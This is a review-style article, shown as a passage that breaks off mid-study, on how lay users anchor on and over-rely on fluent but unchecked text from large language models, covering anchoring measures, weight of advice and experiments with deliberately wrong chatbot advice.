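# Anchoring and over-reliance when lay users meet plausible, unchecked output from large language models

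## What anchoring and over-reliance are and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text on request, and many people now use one to draft letters, summaries or advice. Suppose a housing charity uses one to draft a letter for a tenant whose landlord is keeping a deposit, then asks a volunteer with no legal training to correct it. The draft is polished and names a sum, sets the landlord a deadline and cites a regulation. The volunteer fixes the spelling of the tenant's name, softens one sentence and sends the letter without changing the sum, the deadline or the regulation.

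Two lines of research bear on what happened to her judgement. Psychologists study anchoring, in which a person's judgement is pulled towards something they saw beforehand more than the information in it justifies. The thing they saw, called the anchor, can be a number, a claim or a whole draft. Researchers who study how people use machines describe over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting or failing to use output that is right. The volunteer is a lay user because she has little training or experience in the subject of the text, however skilled she may be with computers. The letter is unvetted output because nobody competent in the subject has checked it.

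Whether she over-relied depends on whether the letter was right, which she can't tell. Nobody can observe what she would have written without the draft, so nobody can directly tell whether it anchored her. Most of the measures researchers use try to compensate for one of these two missing pieces of information.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The classic demonstration of anchoring is a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) recounts that the spin looked random, but the experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate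 was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

A number from a wheel carries no information about the United Nations. A sensible person would ignore it, so the whole gap of 20 points counts as anchoring. The anchoring index expresses that gap as a share of the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

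For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean the two groups' estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), which also set out a stricter method for choosing anchors. They first had a separate calibration group answer the questions with no anchor. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th, so that each was extreme but still an answer a real person might give. The calibration group's answers also provide a common scale for pooling results from questions in different units. They supply the no-anchor baseline missing from the wheel experiment, whose two medians alone do not show whether the 10 lowered estimates or the 65 raised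 them.

Anchors can also come from a person's own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence in rising order, starting 1 × 2 × 3, and 2,250 among those who saw it in falling order, starting 8 × 7 × 6. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted far too little from that result. This complicates the next measure, which begins by asking people for a guess.

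### Weight of advice, and what to do when the draft comes first

In the standard advice-taking experiment a person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and may then revise. Weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 200, hears 300 and settles on 260 has moved 60 of the 100 points toward the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. If two estimates are independent and equally good, averaging them is a sound policy, and that gives a weight of 0.5. People in these experiments usually give advice a weight closer to 0.4. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and researchers commonly score a move away from the advice as zero, which raises averages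 slightly. A high weight can be justified, since a person who knows nothing about a question should move most of the way toward a real expert's estimate.

The formula needs a first estimate, and the volunteer never made one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish sequential set-ups, where people decide alone before they see the machine's recommendation, from concurrent ones, where they see the recommendation from the start. They point out that much real decision-making is concurrent. When a draft arrives first, its anchoring effect can be measured only by comparing groups. The charity could give half its volunteers, chosen at random, a letter claiming 400 pounds and the other half the same letter claiming 1,200. If the median claims in the corrected letters were 600 and 900 pounds, the anchoring index would be 300/800, or about 0.38. A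 third group writing from scratch would show how much volunteers claim without a draft. This method measures the effect on groups, so it can't show whether the draft influenced a particular volunteer.

Asking people to write down an estimate before they open the draft changes what they do next. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor their second decision on their own first guess. Himmelstein (2023), in *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief*, tested the effect of asking by leaving the question out for some participants and filling in their missing first estimates statistically. These participants revised their beliefs more often and gave the advice more weight than those who were asked. In a second task, predicting baseball games, asking for a first estimate also made a clear difference, though the usual model of advice-taking fitted those results poorly. Yaniv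 (2012) and a co-author suggest that such differences arise because people without an opinion of their own consider all the opinions offered and look for the middle, while people who already have one process advice differently.

So weight of advice, when measured in an experiment that asks for a first guess, probably understates how much a draft influences someone who reads it without first forming their own answer. The size of the understatement likely varies with the task, as the baseball result suggests.

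### Four cases of reliance

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can classify it by whether the model was right and whether the person accepted the model's answer.

| | Person follows the model | Person overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct decision |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, defines the two errors in the same way. It uses the term "appropriate reliance" only when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

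We cannot tell which of these cases people are in just from how often they follow a model. Schoeffer and colleagues work through an example with ten yes-or-no decisions and a model that is right on seven. A person who follows all ten recommendations gets seven right, and one who overrides all ten gets three. If a person follows exactly seven, and those are the seven correct ones, she gets all ten decisions right. Each time she follows a wrong recommendation instead, she must also override a correct one, so she gets two more decisions wrong. Her accuracy can therefore be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, even though she follows the model equally often in each case. The same problem appears in a real experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 non-professionals judged used-car prices with advice from GPT-5.1. The experimenters had arranged for the advice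 to be right on 75% of trials. Participants followed it on only about 70%, but still accepted most of the wrong advice.

By the same accounting, a person checking a model's answers is more accurate than the model only if her correct overrides outnumber her mistaken ones. She can't make more correct overrides than the model makes errors, so her overrides must number less than twice the model's errors. If the model is right 70% of the time, she must therefore follow it on more than 40% of decisions to beat it. If it is right 90% of the time, she must follow it on more than 80%. Following a very accurate model nearly all the time may therefore be the right choice.

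Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean following a model's recommendations more often than the model is right, while the review and most experimenters apply the word to single decisions. If a model is right seven times out of ten, a person who follows seven of its ten recommendations does not over-rely by the first definition, but may still have followed all three wrong ones. Here the word means following a wrong recommendation in a single decision, or giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants.

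Agreement with a model doesn't always show reliance on it. If the volunteer would have written "14 days" herself, leaving it in the letter is no evidence that she relied on the model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* to studies that only count how often people agree with a model. One remedy is to count switches from a first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this idea in its version of the four cases, defining over-reliance as changing a correct decision after seeing wrong advice. It excludes cases where the first decision already matched the advice, because reliance can't be distinguished from coincidence there. This test is stricter, but it again requires a first estimate, with all its side effects. It also leaves out people who had no view to begin with, as is often the case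 for lay users reading about an unfamiliar subject.

Letters are harder to score than yes-or-no decisions. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, a reader may accept an argument but reject the recommendation it supports, or trust the general direction of a text but doubt one fact in it. Researchers can count how many words change between the draft and the final version, but a volunteer who rewrote every sentence would then score as highly independent even if they kept a wrong deadline. Many experimenters therefore plant an error in the text and record who catches it.

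### Anchoring, automation bias, persuasion and delegation

Several processes could explain why the volunteer left the deadline in the letter unchanged. In anchoring, she thinks about the deadline but starts from the model's figure and ends up too close to it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. In this case, the tenancy agreement on her desk gives another date, but she either doesn't look at it or discounts it. In persuasion, the reason given in the letter convinces her that the deadline is right, and she would still defend it next week without the letter in front of her. In deliberate delegation, she has decided, perhaps sensibly, that checking would take more time than it is worth.

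Any of these can lead to over-reliance if the deadline is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude. A person can distrust a model and still use its answer because she is in a hurry.

Researchers disagree about how often "anchoring" is the right name. Collins criticizes two 2022 experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, with help from a simple statistical model. The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and showed them 15 practice cases consistent with that figure. They then reversed eight of the model's predictions in the 36 test cases, lowering its accuracy to 58%. Workers with 25 seconds per case departed from the reversed predictions more often than workers with less time, and Rastogi and colleagues interpreted this as anchoring that weakens as people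 get time to adjust. Collins replies that people who have been told the model is 85% accurate, and have seen this confirmed, have good reason to follow it. He adds that the experiments recorded only disagreement with the model. Workers would show the same pattern of disagreement whether they were adjusting from an anchor or deferring to the model unless a prediction looked clearly wrong.

Collins finds more support in the second experiment, where workers without the model did better than assisted workers when the model was wrong and worse when it was right. The conditions that made people less likely to follow bad predictions also made them less likely to follow good ones. Collins concludes that in statistical tasks, where models generally beat unaided people, the more common mistake is departing from the model too much.

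That correction is fair for predictions with a stated track record. It applies less well to the letter, because nobody has given the volunteer an accuracy figure for housing law. She has to guess one, mainly from how the letter reads. Researchers also cannot tell from her behaviour alone which process was at work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that outcome-based measures cannot separate active, rational reliance from blind compliance. To tell them apart, researchers also need a record of what people did along the way, such as whether they opened a source or asked a follow-up question.

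### How a text can be fluent and false

How a letter reads is a poor guide to whether it is right, because of how language models produce text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers fit it to huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and it composes a reply by predicting one word after another. A made-up regulation with a plausible name and number fits the pattern of a legal letter about as well as a real one. Developers also train models towards accurate answers, and many products now fetch relevant web pages for the model to draw on. These measures help, but errors remain. Sadeddine and colleagues list invented content (usually called hallucination), weak logical reasoning, and misconceptions that are also common among people. Ibrahim and colleagues add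 that models state false claims in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones.

Sadeddine and colleagues were writing about the GPT-4 generation, which they counted among the most powerful models of the time. The leading models of late 2026 err less often than those of 2024, but unevenly, and a model can answer a hard question correctly and then get a simple detail wrong a paragraph later. Fewer errors mean fewer occasions for over-reliance, but each remaining error is harder to find because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, the output of a more capable system looks more convincing. If the charity's model gets 49 letters in 50 right, a volunteer who judges each letter as a whole to be right or wrong can improve on the model's accuracy only if she overrides fewer than 4% of them, and the wrong letter will look much like the rest.

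## Why fluent text should sway people who know little of a subject

A volunteer who doubts a figure in a letter written by a model still has to choose another. Psychologists have two main accounts of why her new figure will probably be too close to the model's. On both accounts, the effect is stronger when she knows little about the subject.

### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and don't move far enough from it. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, set out the steps. Suppose someone is asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles. If she decides it is longer, she tries higher numbers until one seems reasonable. If she would accept anything between 1,800 and 4,000 miles, she stops near 1,800 when she starts from 1,200, and near 4,000 when she starts from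 6,000. The less she knows about rivers, the wider that range is and the further apart the two answers are.

The clearest cases involve anchors that people supply themselves. People asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, remember that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature, and work downwards. Epley and Gilovich argued in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) that such adjustments fall short because people stop once they reach a plausible value. The open-science group FORRT, in its entry *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists two attempts to replicate parts of that work, one that failed and one that had mixed results.

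In decades of experiments, paying people for accuracy mostly didn't move their estimates further from an anchor that the experimenter provided. It should have done so if people stop adjusting early because thinking takes effort. Simmons and colleagues think this is because people often don't know which direction to adjust. They imagine someone who sees the figure 500,000, guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs, and then learns that she will earn money for being close. She has no idea whether 520,000 is too low, so she may keep her estimate or even move it back towards 500,000. In their experiments, incentives did move people further from the anchor when they were sure of the direction. The volunteer may feel that 1,200 pounds can't be quite right without knowing whether tenants usually get more or less, so asking her to take more care won't necessarily help.

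This account also predicts that people in a hurry will end up closer to the anchor, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no effect of time in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were far too high or far too low. Estimates averaged about 1,570 km more after high hints than after low ones, and a two-minute limit didn't significantly change that gap. The limit halved the time people took, but they didn't report feeling more hurried, so the pressure may have been mild. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the model, though they still expect some theory of adjustment to turn out right.

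### Finding reasons why the anchor could be right

Adjustment also doesn't easily explain the effect of anchors that seem reasonable from the start. If 1,200 pounds looks like a good claim, the volunteer has no reason to begin adjusting. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed a different mechanism for such cases, which they called selective accessibility. A person comparing a quantity with an anchor tests whether the two could be equal by looking for facts that would fit. Asked whether African countries make up more or less than 65% of the United Nations, she recalls that Africa is huge and that it has more countries than she can name. She still has those facts in mind when she makes her own estimate, and they push it up.

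Their first experiment compared this idea with a simpler one, that the number just stays in memory. They asked 32 students whether a landmark, such as the Brandenburg Gate, was taller or shorter than a high or a low figure. Some students then estimated its height and others its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups were 1.75 standard deviations apart. When the dimension changed, the gap was only 0.24. A number that just stayed in memory should have affected both estimates equally. The smaller gap fits the first idea, because facts about a building's height are of little use for judging its width.

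Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe a more direct test in *Anchoring effect*. German participants compared the average price of a car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then judged as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. They recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after the high price, and words such as "VW" faster after the low price.

Newer work has challenged this account too, so neither mechanism is securely established. Röseler and colleagues cite two later papers as having falsified it. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues that both mechanisms operate, and Simmons and colleagues had already pointed out that the two are logically compatible.

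The evidence for the effect itself is much stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, and it remains large after corrections for unpublished failures. But the results vary enormously between experiments, so we can't use that average to predict how much a draft letter will influence a volunteer.

### What knowledge does and doesn't protect against

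Strack and Mussweiler suggest that the less people know about a subject, the more values they find plausible. A person who believes that the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long can ignore any anchor. Someone who only knows roughly how long rivers get can reject 25,000 miles but has no reason to reject 2,000. This matters for language models because their mistakes tend to resemble things that people really write. The volunteer would immediately question a letter demanding 90,000 pounds for a lost deposit, but not one demanding 1,200 when the right sum is 700.

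Even absurd anchors have some influence. Strack and Mussweiler found that asking about an age of 140 raised people's estimates of Gandhi's age. Mussweiler and colleagues concluded from such results that it doesn't matter how extreme an anchor is. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found instead that more extreme anchors had larger effects, as did anchors people saw while mentally occupied with something else.

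Anchoring affects experts too. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents a ten-page booklet with the information needed to value a house. Only the list price differed between booklets, from $65,900 to $83,900, and the agents' valuations rose with it. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment, found an anchoring index of 67% among professional agents. But sellers usually have some reason for their asking price, so an agent who takes it into account isn't necessarily making a mistake.

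The courtroom experiments are harder to dismiss. Englich and Mussweiler gave trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience the file of a rape case and a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months. The demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, about a third of the gap between the demands.

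In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), junior lawyers threw dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case and wrote down the result themselves, as Englich (2006) describes in *Blind or Biased?*. The experimenters had loaded the dice to produce three or nine months. Although 79% of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, those who had thrown nine gave longer sentences than those who had thrown three. Across these studies, experienced judges were swayed as much as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling surer of their sentences.

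Other research finds that knowledge does reduce anchoring. In *Knowledge matters* (Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann, 2013), people in the United States and India tended to show smaller anchoring effects on questions about their own country than about the other one. Giving people relevant information also shrank the effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, found that greater knowledge was associated with smaller anchoring effects across the literature.

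These findings fit together better if people's protection comes from knowing which values are normal. Englich reports that experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to fifteen months in prison. Their experience had evidently not taught them a usual sentence for that case. A volunteer who has seen fifty deposit disputes resolved knows roughly what tenants get, but someone who has studied housing law and never seen a settlement may be nearly as easily swayed as a beginner.

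### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

A letter also makes claims that aren't numbers, such as which regulation applies. When people judge whether a claim is true, they can compare it with what they remember, but they also go by how easily it reads, which psychologists call fluency. The main evidence is the illusory truth effect, in which people find a repeated statement easier to process than a new one and then rate it as truer.

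Researchers had assumed that the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer, works only on people who don't know the answer. Fazio, Brashier and Payne tested this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using false statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth." Repetition made such statements seem truer even to participants who showed on a later test that they knew better. A statistical model of the answers suggested that people sometimes go by fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge available, which Fazio and colleagues called knowledge neglect. If people searched their memories first and used fluency only when they found nothing, knowledge would protect them. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) takes up the rival model that Fazio and colleagues proposed, in which fluency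 dominates.

These experiments varied repetition, not the quality of the prose, so applying their results to a model's letter requires an inference. Still, somebody correcting a draft reads it several times. If the effect carries over, a false deadline will feel more familiar to the volunteer after her third pass through the letter, though she has only improved the sentences around it and checked nothing. A beginner also knows nothing that contradicts the claim, so she relies from the start on how it reads.

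### How a whole draft can anchor

Nearly all the classic anchoring experiments use a single number, but a volunteer who starts from a draft may keep its claims, its framing and its list of considerations. If the letter treats the dispute as one about late payment, she will probably correct the dates without asking whether the landlord was entitled to deduct anything for cleaning. If selective accessibility is right, each argument in the draft also makes it easier for her to think of similar arguments, but doesn't help her think of ones that support a different conclusion.

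The size of the correction may also put her off. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome lay within a smaller distance of the anchor. Similarly, someone editing a letter could be comfortable moving a deadline by a week but reluctant to delete two of its four paragraphs because that feels too drastic. This is only an analogy, since nobody in the anchoring literature has shown the effect for letters.

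Omissions are the hardest problem for a novice. Suppose the landlord also broke a rule about registering deposits, which would entitle the tenant to extra compensation, and the letter doesn't mention it. The volunteer can look up a deadline that the letter gets wrong, but she would notice the missing claim only if she already knew that such claims exist. A housing lawyer knows what to look for and checks whether the letter includes it.

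The anchoring index can't measure the effect of an omission, because an omission has no value to put in the formula. An experimenter could instead write two versions of the draft, each leaving out a different valid claim, and count how often each claim appears in the finished letters. A third group writing from scratch would show which claims volunteers think of unaided. If they would have missed the registration rule anyway, leaving it out of the draft hasn't harmed the tenant.

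### When a novice should follow the model

The volunteer's reliance on the draft can be sensible, though so far it has looked like a weakness. We can use simple statistics to work out when it is sensible.

Suppose a person and a model each estimate the same quantity. Neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The person gives the model's estimate a weight *w* and keeps 1 − *w* for her own. The variance of her combined error is then

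(1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × adviser's variance

This is smallest when

*w* = own variance / (own variance + adviser's variance)

If a novice's typical error (the standard deviation) is 30 pounds and a model's is 15, her best weight on the model is 900 / (900 + 225), or 0.8. An expert with a typical error of 10 pounds should give the same model a weight of only 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.31. The last row below shows the novice on a kind of case where the model's typical error rises to 60 pounds.

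| | Own error | Model's error | Best weight on model | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30 | 15 | 0.80 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Expert | 10 | 15 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Novice, where the model is weak | 30 | 60 | 0.20 | 26.8 | 48.4 |

The novice in the first row more than halves her error by relying heavily on the model. If she gave it a weight of 0.4, about what people give advice in experiments, her error would be 19 pounds, which is larger than with heavy reliance. In the last row, relying on the model just as heavily raises her error from 30 pounds to 48, and she can't tell from the letter that this case is different. A novice should therefore rely on a good model more than an expert does, but this reliance harms her when the model is wrong and she can't tell.

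If the model always claims too little, no weighting of this kind removes the bias. A novice may also have learned her beliefs from the same websites that developers used to train the model, in which case the two will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the novice in the first row should give the model a weight of 1 instead of 0.8, so her own guess adds nothing. Her agreement with the model is then much weaker evidence than it seems to her.

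### The dispute over what to call it

Collins objects that researchers often say "anchoring" when they mean this kind of deference. He mainly criticises *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which reports the student-prediction experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. He argues that the workers in those experiments had good reason to trust a model described to them as 85% accurate. He also reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who could change ten of an algorithm's forecasts made them worse on average.

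The label "anchoring" has still spread to other papers. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making*, a 2024 review, cites Rastogi and colleagues for the claims that decisions made with AI are prone to anchoring bias and that more time can reduce it.

The best reply to Collins starts from the definition in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, which is more careful than he allows. Rastogi and colleagues don't define anchoring as following the model. They begin with an ideal reasoner who combines her own evidence with the model's prediction by Bayes' rule, and then add an exponent, β, to the model's part. Somewhat simplified:

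final odds = odds from own evidence × (odds that the model is right)^β

A β of 1 is rational and anchoring means a β above 1, so a person can defer to a model without being anchored by it.

Collins criticizes them for measuring only agreement with the model. A worker who believes the model is 85% accurate gives its prediction odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. Another worker might believe it is 70.8% accurate, its actual accuracy on its training data. That gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, but if this worker is anchored, a β of 2 squares the odds to about 5.9 to 1. Although only the second worker is biased, the two will make nearly the same choices.

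A rough calculation from the paper's numbers supports Collins. The predictions that Rastogi and colleagues reversed in the first experiment came from cases in which the model had given the correct answer a probability of 60% to 80%, so the facts on the screen favoured that answer by 4 to 1 at most. A worker who trusted the 85% figure should have accepted the reversed prediction every time, because its odds of 5.7 to 1 outweighed those facts. But the 47 workers rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. By the paper's own definition, many of them gave the model too little weight, unless they doubted the 85% or were overconfident in their own reading.

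The second experiment, with 479 workers, is better evidence of harm. Workers in this experiment could see three useful facts about each student that the model lacked. On cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence, workers who did not see its prediction were right 61.8% of the time. Workers who saw the prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time. Extra time alone made almost no difference, since a group with 18 seconds scored 36.4%. When the screen also showed that the model's confidence was low, accuracy rose to 43.8%. The workers therefore responded to information about reliability, as people who were deferring to the model would, but they stayed 18 points below those who had never seen the prediction. Anchoring could explain the remaining gap, but it could also be that workers gave little weight to "low" confidence because they had heard "85% accurate"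 at the start.

The dice experiment with lawyers shows that anchors can sway people who have no reason to defer to them. But *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds reduced or even null effects for random numbers, which suggests that much of the effect in ordinary anchoring experiments comes from people treating the number as a hint. For a volunteer with a letter written by a model, deference probably has the larger effect, and anchoring adds to it.

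### How to tell anchoring from deference

Changing the reading order is one way to separate the two. Someone who weighs evidence by Bayes' rule reaches the same answer whether she sees the model's letter before the tenant's file or after it. If volunteers who read the letter first end up closer to its view than those who read it last, something other than its information value is affecting their judgment. Experiments with AI summaries have found such order effects. The experimenter also needs to record how long people spend on the file, because those who read the letter first may skip the file.

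Another way is to make the output uninformative and see whether it still sways people. The charity could repeat its comparison of letters claiming 400 and 1,200 pounds, but tell volunteers that the software fills in the sum at random as a placeholder. Volunteers who were only deferring to the software would then ignore the figure. It is hard to convince people that a figure is random, which is why the lawyers had to throw the dice themselves.

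An experimenter can also discredit the letter after people have read it, for example by revealing that the model wrote it for a different tenant. A person who adopted the sum with little scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, should drop it on hearing this. An anchored person may not, because the thoughts the sum brought to mind remain. Mussweiler and colleagues report one anchoring effect that was still present a week later, and another that persisted even though participants had been warned that the number would distort their answers and in which direction. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds that measures against the bias do tend to reduce it, so anchoring is unlikely to be completely immune to warnings. The experimenter must discredit the letter's reasons as well as its sum, because a volunteer who still finds the reasons convincing will look anchored when she has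 in fact been persuaded.

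## Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong

To judge whether a user relies too much on an AI's draft, experimenters need to know whether the draft is right. Some therefore choose questions with known answers and decide when the AI will be wrong. They then compare people who have the AI with people who don't. People who can tell good advice from bad should beat the unaided group when the AI is right and do about as well when it is wrong. If people with the AI do worse than the unaided group when it is wrong, some of them have given up right answers they would have reached alone.

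It helps to choose at random which questions the AI answers wrongly. A model's own mistakes might cluster on questions that people also find hard, so comparing good advice with bad would partly mean comparing easy questions with hard ones.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments of this kind, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The participants worked on seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10.

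Each puzzle came with a chat window running GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which participants could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject. Shaw defends this set-up in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, arguing that showing people a ready-made "AI answer" is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a working chatbot.

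In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The unaided group solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right, about 25 percentage points more than the unaided group, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less. They were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% against 65% in the unaided group. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the rest.

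These accuracy figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people left the chat window shut. If an unopened window had no effect, wrong advice must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did open it (14.3 divided by 0.528, the share of such puzzles). By the same reasoning, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points.

### Two published figures for following wrong advice

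Participants who opened the chat adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave also report that people adopted the chatbot's wrong answer on 73.2% of the trials in which they opened the chat and received one. The 79.8% figure measures the same thing but comes from the first experiment alone. The 73.2% pools all three experiments and a small online sample, so it includes people who had a time limit and people who earned money for right answers. The paid group adopted wrong answers on only 57.9% of such trials, which lowers the average. Across these pooled trials, participants overrode the chatbot and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

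The technology site Ars Technica, in a passage quoted by *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reported that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time, but didn't mention that this figure excludes everyone who never opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened the chat and adopted its answer on about 42% of all the puzzles for which it was wrong.

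Even that overstates how often the chatbot misled them. The planted error was always the answer that tempts people even without advice, and the unaided group got more than half the puzzles wrong. Since wrong advice lowered the scores of people who opened the chat by about 27 points, roughly a third of those who adopted it would have been right without it, and the rest would probably have been wrong anyway.

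Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI answer with little scrutiny, from cognitive offloading, in which she uses the AI to help her own reasoning. But they counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender and every correct override as offloading. Someone who worked through the explanation carefully, made the same mistake as the chatbot and agreed with it would count as having surrendered. So would someone who knew that ChatGPT usually solves such puzzles and saw no reason to check. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the system is better than the person. Their experiments measure the harm of deferring to a wrong answer much better than they measure how little people thought about it.

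### Trust, hurry and money

Some participants resisted wrong advice far more than others. In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had odds about three quarters lower. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, and they opened the chat less often. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

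Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but did not clearly make them worse at judging advice. In the second experiment, with 485 people, half had 30 seconds per puzzle. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Participants adopted wrong advice about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%). However, when Shaw and Nave pooled all their data, they found that time pressure shifted people from correctly overriding the chatbot towards surrendering to it.

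In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and adopted right advice slightly more often too. This is the study's best evidence that people can learn to rely on a chatbot more selectively, although the accuracy figures are less encouraging.

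| | Correct without AI | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With wrong advice, the ordinary group scored 12 points lower than it did unaided, and the paid group scored 19 points lower. The unaided scores come from one puzzle per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 may be noise. Still, the results show no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. The bonus and feedback made people better at solving puzzles, and someone who has solved a puzzle can see that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

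The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Participants also had few chances to learn from the feedback. Each had the chatbot for six puzzles, and it was wrong on about half of them, so a person who consulted it half the time would have seen only one or two errors. The housing volunteer has even less chance to learn from errors, since she may not find out that a deadline was wrong until months later, if ever.

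### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A lay user reading about housing law usually can't check an answer the way anyone can check the bat-and-ball puzzle, by adding up the two prices. Often the most accurate answer she could give is "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether people still say this when an AI offers them an answer.

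Their five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that people seldom write about online, because a language model trained on text is likely to make them up. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, did so almost every time. It described the white and red uniform as blue on one occasion and bright yellow on another. Participants could always decline to answer.

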